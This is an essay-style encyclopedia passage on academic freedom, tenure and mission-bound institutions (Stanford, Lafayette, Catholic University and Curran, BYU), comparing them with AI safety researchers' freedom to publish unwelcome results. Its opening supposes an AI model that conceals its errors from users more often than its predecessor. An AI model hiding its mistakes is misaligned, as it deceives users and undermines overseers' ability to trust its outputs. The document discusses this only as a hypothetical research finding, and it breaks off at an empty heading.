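# Academic freedom at religious universities and the freedom of AI safety researchers to publish unwelcome findings

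## Academic freedom, tenure and institutions with a mission

Academic freedom is the freedom of scholars to research, publish and teach by the standards of their field, without punishment for their conclusions. American professors wrote its main rules in the first half of the twentieth century, after disputes with the founders, trustees and churches that controlled their universities. Companies that build artificial intelligence now employ researchers to study whether their systems are safe. The best known of these companies say they have a purpose beyond profit, much as church colleges say they have one beyond scholarship.

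Suppose a researcher at an AI company spends months testing its newest model and finds that the model conceals its errors from users more often than the previous one did. Someone must then decide whether to publish the paper as written, remove the table that shows this result, wait until after the product launch, or keep the paper inside the company. The president of a church university faces a similar decision when a historian there finds archival evidence that contradicts the church's account of its own origins. Both results are unwelcome findings, meaning that they undercut what the researcher's institution says about itself, its doctrine or its products. Both employers are mission-bound institutions, which publicly commit themselves to a purpose beyond scholarship or profit and expect staff to serve it. Universities have argued for more than a century over who may make such decisions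 and what may happen to a researcher who resists them.

### Stanford in 1900, Lafayette in 1913

Edward Ross taught economics and sociology at Stanford, which Jane Stanford had founded with her late husband, a senator with a railroad fortune. Ross backed the free coinage of silver in the 1896 election, favored city ownership of utilities, and opposed Asian immigration on racial as well as economic grounds. Jane Stanford wanted him out. The university's president, David Starr Jordan, resisted for some months, then accepted Ross's resignation in November 1900 and ended his employment at once when Ross took the story to the newspapers. Jordan denied that Ross's opinions were the reason and said he was "not the proper man for the place he held." Three economists inquired by letter and compared that answer with Jordan's earlier praise of Ross as one of the university's best teachers. Their report,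 the Committee of Economists' *The Dismissal of Professor Ross* (1901), concluded that Jane Stanford objected at least partly to his public statements. According to Stanford Magazine's *Century At Stanford* (2000), she defended herself by saying that Ross had broken the founders' rule of nonpartisanship and that he was a racist.

At Lafayette College, a Presbyterian institution in Pennsylvania, the dispute was about religion. John Mecklin taught philosophy there and included evolutionary theory in his courses. In 1913 the president, Ethelbert Warfield, read some examination papers from Mecklin's course on the psychology of religion, found them "simply astonishing," and insisted that philosophy teaching be "consistent with the professions made by its authorities." He gave Mecklin the choice of explaining himself or leaving. Mecklin wrote to Ross, whom he didn't know, for help finding another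 post, appeared twice before a committee of the governing board, and resigned. The philosopher Arthur Lovejoy led an inquiry for two scholarly associations, but Warfield refused to answer its questions. According to Academe Blog's *The Mecklin Case* (2014), Lovejoy's committee found that the college disapproved of the "mere presentation" to students of philosophical views it thought seriously wrong. Students drummed on the chapel pews whenever Warfield rose to speak, and Warfield resigned in February 1914.

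Accounts differ on which case mattered more. *Academic Freedom and the Catholic University* (Breen and Strang, 2019) traces the modern American idea of academic freedom directly to Ross's firing, while Academe Blog gives Mecklin the larger part in setting the new profession's agenda. The two cases involved some of the same people. Lovejoy had left Stanford in the wake of the Ross affair, and Edwin Seligman of Columbia University, who led the economists' inquiry, went on to chair the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) committee that wrote the profession's first statement of principles. The AAUP first met in January 1915 and has set and policed American norms of academic freedom ever since. Most of the early cases concerned politics, with religion second, as Marsden (1993) notes in *The Ambiguities of Academic Freedom*. Ross lost his post over speeches and Mecklin over a class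 he taught, neither over published research, and the rules that followed mostly covered public speaking and teaching.

### The argument of 1915

The AAUP's *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure* begins its argument with the lay trustees who legally control most American colleges and the question of whom they answer to.

Seligman's committee held that if a church sets up a college on the express understanding that it will spread the faith, the trustees may demand "that everything be subordinated to that end." It took the same view of a school endowed by a manufacturer to teach the advantages of tariffs, or by a donor to spread socialism. The committee called these proprietary institutions and declined to say whether they ought to exist. It insisted only that they "should not be permitted to sail under false colors," meaning that they should not pass for places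 of free inquiry while prescribing the answers.

According to the committee, all other universities hold a public trust. State universities plainly do. The committee argued that private universities do too, because they ask the general public for money and moral support as nonpartisan places of learning, and in doing so give up any right to "bind the reason or the conscience of any professor." A board may still impose such restrictions, but it must then describe the university honestly when it asks for money.

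The committee argued that the public supports scholars in order to hear what people with long training have concluded, and gains nothing if they only repeat the views of those who endow or manage the university. Legislators who take expert advice need to trust that the expert has no stake in the answer. For the same reason, the committee wanted scholars to have no financial inducement to reach one conclusion over another. A professor's main duty was therefore to the public and the profession. Trustees appoint professors, but professors are "not in any proper sense the employees" of the trustees. The committee compared them to federal judges, whom a president appoints but cannot instruct. The comparison also supports protecting trustees from blame for professors' conclusions, since nobody blames a president for every ruling of every judge.

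The freedom covers only conclusions "gained by a scholar's method and held in a scholar's spirit," and the committee left it to other scholars to judge whether a given piece of work qualifies. A lay board could judge whether a professor had neglected assigned duties or committed a grave moral offense, but it lacked the competence to judge matters of opinion, and outsiders would always suspect its motives. The committee warned that if the profession would not discipline its own incompetent members, others would do so less well.

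The committee also asked colleges that impose a religious or partisan test on their faculty to define the test clearly and to name the person or body with authority to interpret it in a dispute. At Lafayette, Warfield had announced the test and applied it in the same letter.

The Declaration has no procedure for resolving a dispute over a manuscript, which makes it hard to apply to an AI laboratory. The committee listed freedom of research first among the parts of academic freedom, then set it aside because it was "almost everywhere so safeguarded" that the danger seemed slight. The principle does cover publication; the committee called "complete and unlimited freedom to pursue inquiry and publish its results" the first condition of progress. But its practical proposals deal with appointments and dismissals, and it apparently did not expect disputes over manuscripts.

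### The 1940 Statement and its escape clause

American universities write a shorter text into their handbooks, the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*. The AAUP negotiated it with the Association of American Colleges, which represented the colleges themselves. More than 280 scholarly and educational organizations have since endorsed it.

The Statement entitles teachers to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results," provided they do the rest of their job adequately. A note extends the word "teacher" to researchers at academic institutions who do no teaching. The only other condition is that "research for pecuniary return" should rest on an understanding with the institution's authorities. This is the closest the Statement comes to addressing commercial research, and it leaves the terms for the researcher and the institution to negotiate.

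The most disputed sentence, known as the limitations clause, is in the next paragraph, on teaching. It covers limits on academic freedom "because of religious or other aims of the institution" and requires the institution to state them "clearly" and "in writing at the time of the appointment." The words "or other aims" extend the clause beyond religious institutions. A college devoted to pacifism or free enterprise could invoke it, and so in principle could an institute devoted to the safe development of AI. It is less clear whether any of them could use it to stop a publication, because the clause refers to academic freedom in general but appears among the rules for the classroom, and the sentence on research contains no such exception.

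In 1970 the two associations added a comment saying that most church-related institutions "no longer need or desire" the departure from academic freedom that the clause implied, and that the associations "do not now endorse such a departure." The comment mentions only church-related institutions, and it left the clause in place.

During the 1960s, the AAUP's rules came to be read as allowing a college to limit academic freedom if it gave clear written notice, as Slosar explained in *The AAUP, Academic Freedom, and the Limitations Clause* (1989). An AAUP subcommittee rejected that reading in 1988. Slosar, an AAUP regional director when he wrote the paper, summarized its position this way: "Labeling violations as violations does not change their essential character as violations." The AAUP would rather have notice than no notice, but it holds every institution that calls itself a place of higher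 learning to the same standard. AAUP investigators put it a little differently in their inquiry into a Lutheran seminary in Indiana. They found that the seminary had a right to limit what its faculty wrote and said, and that by using that right it separated itself from the community of institutions that treat academic freedom as central.

Breen and Strang, both law professors, think the AAUP has misread its own text. The clause requires only notice, and in their view it implies that a religious limit may be legitimate and that a college with one is still a real university. More fundamentally, they argue that the 1940 Statement assumes one idea of what a university is and derives academic freedom from it, so it begs the question against a Catholic university that holds some truths as settled. They add that the Statement singles out religious presuppositions even though secular scholars have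 presuppositions too.

They have a fair case on the wording. Slosar himself conceded that the clause attaches no consequence to a written limit, and he reported that the AAUP's own committee was divided over church-related institutions. The deeper complaint is weaker than it first appears, at least against the 1915 argument. Seligman's committee accepted that an institution may organize itself around a doctrine. It objected when such an institution asked the public to trust its scholars as though they were free, and a reader can accept that objection without deciding what a university ought to be.

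### Tenure as a procedure

A promise of academic freedom does little to protect professors if their employer can dismiss them for some other reason or without giving one. Nobody could test Jordan's reason, "not the proper man." To prevent such dismissals, American universities settled on tenure, an appointment that the university can end only for stated causes, which it must prove in a hearing before the professor's peers. A university can still dismiss a tenured professor this way, though people often describe tenure as a job for life.

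Under the 1940 Statement, a professor earns tenure after a probationary period of at most seven years and should have full academic freedom during that period. The AAUP (1958) and the colleges' association set out the steps for dismissal in a joint statement. The AAUP's *Recommended Institutional Regulations on Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1957, last revised in 2023) describes them in more detail. The cause must relate "directly and substantially" to the professor's fitness as a teacher or researcher. Administrators first try to settle the matter by talking with the professor. If that fails, an elected faculty committee makes informal inquiries and advises the president on whether to proceed. To proceed, the president must state the charges in writing, in reasonable detail, and give at least twenty days' notice of a hearing.

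A second elected committee, which took no part in the earlier inquiry, hears the case. The professor may bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the administration's. The institution must prove its case by "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil lawsuits. If the charge is incompetence, the committee must hear from qualified scholars. The professor keeps working during the proceedings, unless that threatens immediate harm to someone, and is paid either way.

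A president who disagrees with the hearing committee of peers must explain why in writing. The governing board can then send the case back with specific objections, and it makes the final decision once the committee has reconsidered. The board can therefore remove a professor whom every colleague supports. Under these rules it cannot do so quietly, because by then there is a written charge, a full transcript and a finding by people who know the field. A dismissed professor with tenure still normally receives a year's notice or salary.

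The Regulations also make it harder for a university to get around these rules by abolishing the job. A university in a severe financial crisis may end tenured appointments, but it has to prove the crisis, and for three years it may not fill the post without first offering it back to the person who lost it.

These recommendations bind a university only where it has adopted them, for instance in its faculty handbook. The only sanction the AAUP itself can impose is censure. When an administration seriously departs from the rules and mediation fails, professors with no prior connection to the case visit the campus and write a report. The AAUP's Council may then vote to put the administration on a public list. The AAUP's *What Is Censure?* dates the practice to 1930. Censure has no legal force, but it warns scholars who are considering jobs at listed institutions, and some AAUP members refuse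 to take them. The AAUP currently lists nearly sixty administrations, including those of Brigham Young University, since 1998, and the Catholic University of America, since 1990, after it stopped the theologian Charles Curran from teaching theology. Many others have reformed their rules and come off the list, but one small Texas college has been on it since 1969.

### The researcher in a company

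A researcher at an American company has almost none of these procedural protections. The usual rule is employment at will. Section 2922 of California's Labor Code, reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024), lets a job with no fixed term end "at the will of either party on notice to the other." The employment lawyer McDonald (2017) writes in *Employment at Will* that in practice this means with or without cause. The employer doesn't have to bring written charges or prove them, and no colleagues hear the case.

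At-will employment has limits. CalChamber's *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, a guide for employers from California's chamber of commerce, warns that at-will status is no defense to most claims of discrimination, retaliation or wrongful termination. California and a few other jurisdictions also protect AI staff who report certain dangers. But these laws only forbid firing for particular reasons, so a company can still fire a researcher because it dislikes a paper, unless a statute or contract forbids it. Tenure allows dismissal only for listed reasons, so a university that dislikes a professor's paper must prove a real failing to dismiss the professor. Protection also depends on the country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British law requires a fair reason for dismissal once an employee has served a qualifying period.

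Company researchers also normally sign confidentiality agreements that cover what they learn at work, very likely including unpublished results about the company's own model. Companies commonly run a publication review as well, in which they can approve, change, delay or block a paper before its release. Much of what reviewers look for is reasonable. A paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards may teach criminals to do it, and a paper on training methods may reveal what the company spent heavily to learn. But the same reviewers can also stop a paper because it makes the product look bad, and a reader outside the company cannot tell which reason it was. A professor who disagrees with colleagues about a manuscript can send it to a journal anyway, but a company researcher who does that may be in breach of contract and can be fired immediately.

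### What the AI companies say they are for

The freedom to publish unwelcome findings is worth discussing at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because all three describe themselves in terms closer to a university's charter. Nobody expects an ordinary business, such as a soft-drink maker, to publish its chemists' doubts.

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." Artificial general intelligence means, roughly, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Since a reorganization in October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its charter commits it to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity." The Long-Term Benefit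 Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the company's directors. Google DeepMind's stated mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity," but it is part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary shareholder-owned corporation.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of others the company affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI's corporation and Anthropic, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike that balance. A researcher who thinks that suppressing a paper betrays the company's purpose therefore has no standing as a researcher to sue, and neither do members of the public whom the purpose is meant to benefit.

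Neither of the two 1915 categories fits these companies well. All three name humanity as their beneficiary, as a public trust would, and they publish safety research that legislators and other scientists use as expert evidence. But they have a proprietor's power over the people who write that research. They also differ from Lafayette in a way that helps the researcher, because a mission to "benefit humanity" does not specify which conclusions are wrong, as Presbyterian doctrine did for Mecklin. A paper showing that a model deceives its users contradicts no creed, and such deception is arguably what the company hired the researcher to find. The paper harms the company's sales, reputation and standing with regulators.

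A manager who wants to hold such a paper back can still appeal to the mission by arguing that publication would help attackers or weaken a careful company against careless rivals. The researcher can cite the same mission as a reason to publish. Because the mission is broad enough to support either side, the outcome depends heavily on who has the authority to interpret it. Seligman's committee wanted colleges with a creed to settle that question before a dispute began.

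## Catholic University of America and Charles Curran, 1967 to 1990

At the Catholic University of America in Washington, both the trustees and the Vatican had a claim to interpret the university's mission, but for about twenty years no dispute required anyone to decide whose claim was stronger. The case of Charles Curran forced that decision. Curran was a priest who taught moral theology, the study of right and wrong conduct in the light of Catholic belief. Unlike Ross and Mecklin, Curran lost his post over published scholarship, and he had tenure.

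American bishops founded the university in 1887 with the approval of Pope Leo XIII. It is a pontifical university, which means it has a charter from the pope and can grant degrees that the Vatican recognizes. The archbishop of Washington serves as its chancellor, and in the 1960s most of its trustees were bishops.

### The strike and the Land O'Lakes statement

Curran arrived in 1965 as an assistant professor and soon published doubts about Catholic teaching on birth control and other sexual matters. In spring 1967 the School of Theology and the Academic Senate, which shares academic government with the president, unanimously recommended promoting him, but the trustees voted to let him go. According to the AAUP investigators' report on the case, *Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1989), the theology faculty refused to teach until the trustees reversed their decision, the whole faculty voted 400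 to 18 to do the same, and the students joined in. The university was effectively closed from April 19 to April 24, when the chancellor announced that the board had changed its mind. Curran got the promotion and a three-year contract.

That July, 26 Catholic educators, including the presidents of Notre Dame, Georgetown and Boston College and an assistant to the president of Catholic University, met at Land O'Lakes, Wisconsin. The International Federation of Catholic Universities' *Land O'Lakes Statement* (1967), which they signed, claims "true autonomy and academic freedom" for Catholic universities against any authority, "lay or clerical, external to the academic community itself." It also requires that Catholicism be "perceptibly present and effectively operative" on campus, chiefly through the work of theologians. It says universities should continually examine and evaluate everything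 the church does, which the signers thought Catholic universities had hardly done. On that view, finding fault with the church is part of a theologian's job, much as finding fault with an AI company's model is part of a safety researcher's.

The signers spoke only for themselves and didn't say who should decide when a theologian's conclusions seemed to make a university less Catholic. William Leahy, a later president of Boston College, argued at a panel reported in the Cushwa Center's *Land O'Lakes and its legacy* that the autonomy sentence had more to do with federal funding than with the church's teaching authority.

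Paul Saunders, who represented Curran in court, wrote in Commonweal in 2000 that the regional accrediting agency had told Catholic University officials there was "serious doubt" that it could accredit the school as an American university. The trustees also feared losing its federal defense contracts. They rewrote the bylaws so that they, rather than the pope, appointed the president, and they cut the clergy to at most half of the board. Administrators called this "depontificalization." The Vatican approved the changes for five years as an experiment.

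### Dissent in 1968 and tenure in 1971

On July 29, 1968, Pope Paul VI issued *Humanae Vitae*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) upholding the church's ban on artificial contraception. The next day Curran spoke for 87 theologians who disagreed in a public statement. More than 600 Catholic academics eventually endorsed it, including twenty from Catholic University. The trustees threatened to suspend the twenty, then ordered an inquiry. A five-member board questioned 38 witnesses and called the statement "a responsible theological dissent." The trustees accepted the board's finding that the professors had behaved properly as academics, but never approved its report as a whole.

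In November 1968 the American bishops published conditions for dissent from noninfallible teaching, which the church presents as authoritative but does not declare free from error. A theologian needed serious reasons, could not attack the church's teaching authority itself, and had to avoid leading believers astray, which the church calls giving scandal. Curran relied on these conditions for the rest of the dispute.

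Curran became a full professor with tenure in 1971. By then the Academic Senate had declared that a university must be free of arbitrary outside constraints, "be they civil or ecclesiastical," and the administration had sent the declaration to the accrediting agency. The trustees had never formally approved it, as the university's lawyers later pointed out, but a professor reading it would reasonably have thought the matter settled.

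### A church license on top of tenure

A canonical mission is a church authorization to teach "in the name of the Church." Saunders traces it to nineteenth-century Germany, where bishops used it to stop governments from taking control of religious teaching. In 1979 Pope John Paul II required it of everyone who taught faith or morals in an ecclesiastical faculty, one that grants degrees on the Vatican's authority. Catholic University had three such faculties, in theology, philosophy and canon law (the church's legal system). The theology department asked the chancellor, Archbishop James Hickey, to seek an exemption, but he refused. The requirement entered the university's Canonical Statutes in 1981, ten years after Curran got tenure.

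A theology professor now needed both tenure and a canonical mission. The university gave tenure after other scholars had judged the professor competent, and could end it only for cause. The chancellor gave the canonical mission on behalf of the church, and could withdraw it for "the most serious reasons," after a faculty hearing and a decision by the trustees. A professor who lost the mission kept tenure but could no longer teach in the theology department. Someone trained only in Catholic theology could be left with a title and a salary but no work.

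There was some doubt about whom the requirement covered. Curran maintained that it didn't apply to him, because his tenure predated the statutes. The statutes also said that the three faculties ran other programs that the rules didn't cover, and only about a fifth of the theology department's students were in the ecclesiastical programs.

### The ruling from Rome

The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican office that guards church teaching, had kept a file on Curran since 1966. In July 1979 it sent him sixteen pages of objections to his published work, and they exchanged letters for seven years. Curran had hedged many of the passages it objected to. He wrote that sex outside marriage was occasionally not wrong, "but the exceptions are quite limited," and that his dissent on abortion was "not all that great." He was blunter about divorce, saying the church should change its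 position. The board of the Catholic Theological Society of America called his disputed views moderate and said most well-known moral theologians shared them.

Curran offered a compromise. He would stop teaching sexual ethics, on which he hadn't given a course for more than a decade, and would acknowledge the duty of the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith to criticize his work. Joseph Ratzinger, the Congregation's head and later Pope Benedict XVI, refused. The Congregation's *Letter to Father Charles Curran* (1986), dated July 25, declares that anyone who dissents as Curran did "is not suitable nor eligible to teach Catholic theology." Ratzinger argued that Catholic theology has an "organic unity" and that its content and method both depend on fidelity to the magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops. On this reasoning, Curran's method would still be at fault if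 he stopped teaching sexual ethics.

Ratzinger also rejected the defense that Curran dissented only from noninfallible teaching. He wrote that some of the disputed teaching was defined doctrine and that Catholics owed "religious submission of intellect and will" to the rest. When Curran complained that nobody had told him who his accusers were, Ratzinger replied that Curran's own works were his accusers, "and they alone." John Paul II approved the decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vatican Punishes U.S. Theologian Over Sex Views*, no American had received this punishment before.

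### What the university did

Hickey began withdrawing the canonical mission on August 18, 1986. The next day the university's president, William Byron, announced that Curran could not continue in the theology department, although the committee that was supposed to hear the case had not yet been formed. In January 1987 Hickey suspended Curran from teaching in the ecclesiastical faculties. Curran offered to teach only students from the other programs. Hickey then threatened to use Canon 812, a church law that requires anyone who teaches theology in higher education to have a mandate from church authorities. Byron then authorized canceling Curran's three spring courses, none of which was on sexual ethics.

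A committee of the Academic Senate began hearings in April. Hickey's lawyers argued that the Vatican's ruling bound the committee and so left it nothing to decide, but the committee disagreed. It treated Curran's competence as established and reported in October that the church could withdraw an authorization it had given, provided that Curran kept his tenure and went on teaching "moral theology and/or ethics" somewhere in the university. Without those guarantees, the committee opposed the withdrawal. Hickey and then the trustees sent the report back, and both times the committee stood by it. In April 1988 the trustees withdrew the mission anyway, without arranging another post for him. Slosar thought hardly any faculty senate in the country was better prepared for such a case than the university's, because of its experience in the 1960s.

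The administration offered Curran courses in social ethics outside the theology department. By Saunders's account, the first offer required him to drop his lawsuit, accept Ratzinger's declaration as binding and never again teach theology at the university. A later offer had fewer conditions but still ruled out Catholic theology. Curran was willing to teach the courses but said he would naturally teach them as a moral theologian, and he refused the conditions. On June 2, 1988, the trustees resolved that the Vatican's declaration bound the university, so the ban now covered departments where nobody needed a canonical mission.

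### How the court read the contract

Curran had sued the university in February 1987, seeking only his place as a professor of theology and no damages. The university argued that canon law governed the suspension and that a civil court therefore could not review it, but one judge rejected that argument. Frederick Weisberg of the District of Columbia Superior Court then tried the case as an ordinary contract dispute. No written contract existed, so Weisberg had to work out what the two sides had understood when they made their agreement. Saunders, who represented the losing side, gives a detailed but hardly neutral account of the ruling of February 28, 1989.

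Weisberg found that Curran's original contract did not require a canonical mission, but that the 1981 statutes became part of the contract when the university adopted them. The theology department had a single faculty, so the requirement covered every professor in it, no matter which students they taught. Curran therefore had no right to teach there.

Weisberg found it harder to decide whether the university had to let Curran teach theology in another department, but he held that it did not. He reasoned that the usual rules of academic freedom and tenure did not apply because the university had acted on a Vatican declaration and had made no judgment about Curran's competence. He added that nobody, "least of all a Catholic priest," could have taken the job without knowing about the university's special relationship with the Vatican.

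Weisberg then described the contract Curran would have needed. Under it, the university would acknowledge its tie to the church but promise never to act against a professor over the religious content of scholarship. If the Vatican tried to withdraw a professor's canonical mission, the university would defend the professor, and if that defense failed, it would guarantee a post in the same field that required no mission. Weisberg wrote that Curran may have thought he had such a contract, but that the university "would never write" one. The university had "wanted it both ways," and on most issues it could honor both its tie to the church and academic freedom. Where the two conflicted, it was free to choose, because it had never promised "that it will always come down on the side of academic freedom."

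Weisberg found that Curran's job had never included a right to teach Catholic theology over the Vatican's objection, not that Curran had given cause for dismissal. Tenure protects a post only as the contract defines it, and in this case a document adopted ten years later changed the definition. The 1940 limitations clause calls for written notice at appointment, but Curran never received specific notice. An AI researcher who relied on a company's public commitment to openness would face a similar difficulty, since such commitments seldom specify what happens when they conflict with the company's other aims. The decision has limited force as precedent, though, because it came from a trial court and Curran did not appeal.

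### The university's case and the reply

The university had a good argument for withdrawing the mission. A canonical mission certifies that a professor teaches in the church's name, and it would be strange if the church could not decide who does so. Ratzinger had also said in 1985 that students have a right to learn what the church actually teaches. The faculty committee, which otherwise sided with Curran, agreed that the church could revoke a qualification it had conferred.

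The university's lawyers went further in a reply printed with the AAUP's report. They wrote that "the physicist is not free to ignore the data of the laboratory" and argued that church teaching is the data of Catholic theology, so a theologian who disregards it breaks the norms of the field. They also pointed out that the university had not revoked anyone's tenure and had offered Curran courses that Weisberg found him perfectly competent to teach. They said Curran had first described his field as "theology and ethics" and narrowed it to Catholic moral theology only after receiving the offer.

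The comparison with physics is weak. When a physicist argues that a measurement is wrong, other physicists judge the argument. Curran's fellow theologians had mostly judged his work to be within the bounds of the discipline, but an office outside the university overruled them.

Curran replied that he had followed the American bishops' conditions of 1968. He said that he had asked the Congregation for six years whether it accepted those conditions, and that it had never answered. He called his dissent "a form of critical loyalty."

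The AAUP investigators concentrated on what happened after Curran lost his canonical mission. Ratzinger had complained that it was contradictory for a man who taught in the church's name to deny its teaching. Without the mission, Curran no longer taught in the church's name, so the contradiction disappeared. The university's Department of Religion and Religious Education, which was not an ecclesiastical faculty, was eager to have him. The investigators concluded that by barring him from teaching Catholic theology even there, the university had effectively taken away his tenure without adequate cause. The university replied that Curran himself had testified that the declaration covered every department. It probably had the better reading of Ratzinger's letter, which refers to Catholic theology without naming a department. But the trustees still had to decide whether to apply the letter in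 a department where nobody taught on the church's behalf, and the investigators' argument on that point is hard to answer.

They wrote that, apart from the suspension, the university had "meticulously observed" due process over the canonical mission. Curran had lawyers, witnesses, a full record and a committee of peers that largely agreed with him, but he still lost the right to teach his subject there. The AAUP censured the administration in 1990. Curran taught at Cornell and the University of Southern California during the dispute and later became a professor at Southern Methodist University in Texas.

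### *Ex corde Ecclesiae* and the mandatum

In August 1990 the pope issued *Ex corde Ecclesiae*, a law for Catholic universities that left ecclesiastical faculties under their own rules. John Paul II (1990) guaranteed autonomy and academic freedom, as the Land O'Lakes signers had wanted, but "within the confines of the truth and the common good." The signers had claimed independence from *external* authority. John Paul II wrote that universities should see bishops "not as external agents but as participants" in their life, and on that view the independence the signers claimed gives universities much less protection from bishops.

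John Paul II held that theologians have the same freedom as other scholars so long as they keep to the methods of their discipline, which include assent to Catholic doctrine in proportion to the authority behind it. Under this definition, dissent like Curran's is a failure of method, so his removal did not breach academic freedom. John Paul II also wanted universities to speak "uncomfortable truths which do not please public opinion," but the Land O'Lakes signers had wanted them to assess the church too.

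The American bishops took a decade to turn this into local rules. According to the encyclopedia entry *Academic Freedom*, the Vatican rejected their 1996 draft and told them to include canon law requirements. One was the mandate, or mandatum, in Canon 812. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Application of Ex corde Ecclesiae for the United States* (2000) took effect on May 3, 2001. Under it, every Catholic who teaches theology at a Catholic university needs a mandatum from the local bishop, who must give written reasons for refusing or removing one.

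The mandatum is weaker than the canonical mission. It acknowledges that a professor teaches within the full communion of the church, but its holders teach "in their own name." Theologians quoted in the Catholic Education Resource Center's *The Mandatum Debuts* generally expected it to change little unless bishops enforced it. At most American Catholic colleges, boards made up mainly of lay people hold legal control and the bishop cannot hire or fire anyone, so the college would have to decide what losing a mandatum meant for a professor's job.

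Saunders warned that what happened to Curran could happen at any university whose governing documents legally tie it to the church. Part of Weisberg's ruling supports this warning. Because of Catholic University's relationship with the Vatican, Curran lost the right to teach theology even in departments that required no canonical mission. But Weisberg also called that relationship "unique," and few other American universities have a papal charter. A theologian elsewhere who wanted to be sure of protection would need something like the contract Weisberg imagined, which would guarantee another post in the same field if a bishop withdrew the mandatum.

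## Brigham Young University and Wheaton College: limits written down in advance

Curran was barred from teaching his subject under a rule that Catholic University adopted ten years after giving him tenure. Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah and Wheaton College in Illinois have done more to warn their professors. BYU published a general test of harm to the university's mission and its church, and Wheaton has a creed that its faculty reaffirm every year. The limitations clause of 1940 requires little more than that. Both institutions still had public disputes over professors whose colleagues wanted to keep them, largely about what the written limit meant.

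### Individual and institutional freedom at BYU

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints owns BYU, pays a large part of its costs and appoints senior church leaders as its trustees. Until 1992 the university had no written policy on academic freedom. A ten-member committee under John Tanner, an associate academic vice president, then drafted one. According to Deseret News' *BYU formalizes statement outlining academic freedom*, Tanner thought the policy mostly set down "the best norms that have always prevailed at BYU." The faculty could comment on the draft but did not vote on it.

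The statement, titled *Academic Freedom*, is based on a distinction between individual and institutional academic freedom. Individual academic freedom is a scholar's freedom "to teach and research without interference," which BYU says includes the right to publish original research in reputable journals. Institutional academic freedom is a university's freedom from outside control, which BYU says includes the right to preserve its religious character. Protecting one often protects the other. When Senator Joseph McCarthy wanted Harvard to fire the physicist Wendell Furry in the 1950s, Harvard kept him, which protected both its independence and his job. The two freedoms conflict when the university itself objects to what a professor has written.

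BYU's drafters conceded that unlimited freedom for professors might make BYU a university like all the others, and that with unlimited freedom for the institution it "could cease to be a genuine university." They therefore made individual freedom the presumption and allowed exceptions only where a professor's conduct or expression "seriously and adversely affects" the university's mission or the church. Their examples were contradicting fundamental church doctrine or policy in public or with students (as opposed to analyzing or discussing it), deliberately attacking the church or its leaders, and breaking the university's honor code. A professor violates the standard only if he or she "can fairly be considered aware" of doing so. The president, the central administration and finally the trustees decide whether there has been harm.

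Under a later passage, BYU also expects professors to be loyal to the university and considers loyalty when it decides on promotion and "continuing status," its name for tenure. The drafters described this expectation as aiming at the university's aspirations "rather than merely at the absence of serious harm." A professor under review therefore had to do more than avoid serious harm, and the best-known BYU cases all came out of such reviews.

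### Farr, Knowlton and Houston

Cecilia Konchar Farr joined the English department in 1990. At a rally in January 1992 and in an off-campus student newspaper, she argued that women should have a political right to choose abortion, although she agreed with her church that abortion was morally wrong. According to the AAUP investigators' 1997 report on BYU, the academic vice president, Stan Albrecht, then met with Farr and read her a trustees' resolution that faculty "should not be involved in public, pro-choice activities." He refused her request for a copy because the board had not officially released it. Albrecht later recalled that she had agreed to stop speaking on the subject, but Farr said she had promised nothing, and she kept speaking about it.

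In 1993 Farr's department split almost evenly on whether to recommend her for reappointment (14 votes), recommend her provisionally (13) or let her go (13). The administration let her go that June. A university council had called her scholarship "sloppy" and faulted her teaching and her "citizenship," a category that at BYU includes loyalty to the church. A day later her department chair wrote that "the case comes to rest" in her activism and her pro-choice positions. Farr appealed, then settled for a year's salary and a statement from university officials that they respected her scholarship and teaching. BYU had a written limit on speech about abortion, which it used against Farr, but it wouldn't give her a copy.

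David Knowlton's case, also from 1993, is closer to a dispute over research. He was an anthropologist who studied Mormonism in Latin America, including the view there that the church's missionary work was "imperialistic." Nearly all reviewers praised his teaching. His opponents called him an "essayist" who published too much in *Sunstone* and *Dialogue*, two Mormon journals that the church does not run, and too little in refereed American anthropology journals. His department chair told the university council that BYU "flirts with ridicule" in holding that he hadn't shown enough promise. BYU declined to reappoint him and later paid him a year's salary to settle. Knowlton believed that the complaints about quality were a pretext for stopping work that might embarrass the church. Reviewers who dislike a conclusion can call the scholarship weak even when it is sound, but sometimes it really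 is weak. The investigators looked at Knowlton's case only briefly, and their evidence doesn't show which happened here.

Gail Turley Houston, who taught Victorian literature, had the strongest file of the three. In 1995 a department committee unanimously backed her for tenure, the department voted 34 to 9 in favor, a college committee voted 4 to 1, and the dean agreed. The file then went to a council of eight professors, all appointed by the academic vice president and chaired by one of his deputies. At this level the file gained new items, including a memo in which she had asked colleagues for money to send white roses to church leaders. The organizers called the roses a reconciling gesture, while BYU called them a protest over excommunications. The new items also included a tape of a six-minute talk at a 1994 symposium run by the foundation that publishes *Sunstone*.

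Latter-day Saint hymns and other texts refer to a Mother in Heaven. In 1991 Gordon Hinckley, then a counselor in the church's highest governing body, told members it was inappropriate to pray to her. In her talk, Houston described her Heavenly Mother holding her during meditations, "which are prayer for me." She asked why her church would want her to forget or deny this figure and said, "I cannot and I will not." In June 1996 BYU refused her tenure for "publicly contradicting fundamental Church doctrine and deliberately attacking the Church."

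Houston appealed to a panel of five, again chosen by the academic vice president. Three of the five were administrators. The law professor representing BYU told the panel it only had to determine whether "a reasonable person could have decided" as the president did, which is a very low standard. The panel upheld the decision and didn't address her complaint about academic freedom, except to say it found no sign that other factors had affected the result. By then she had accepted a job at the University of New Mexico.

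### The AAUP's finding and BYU's answer

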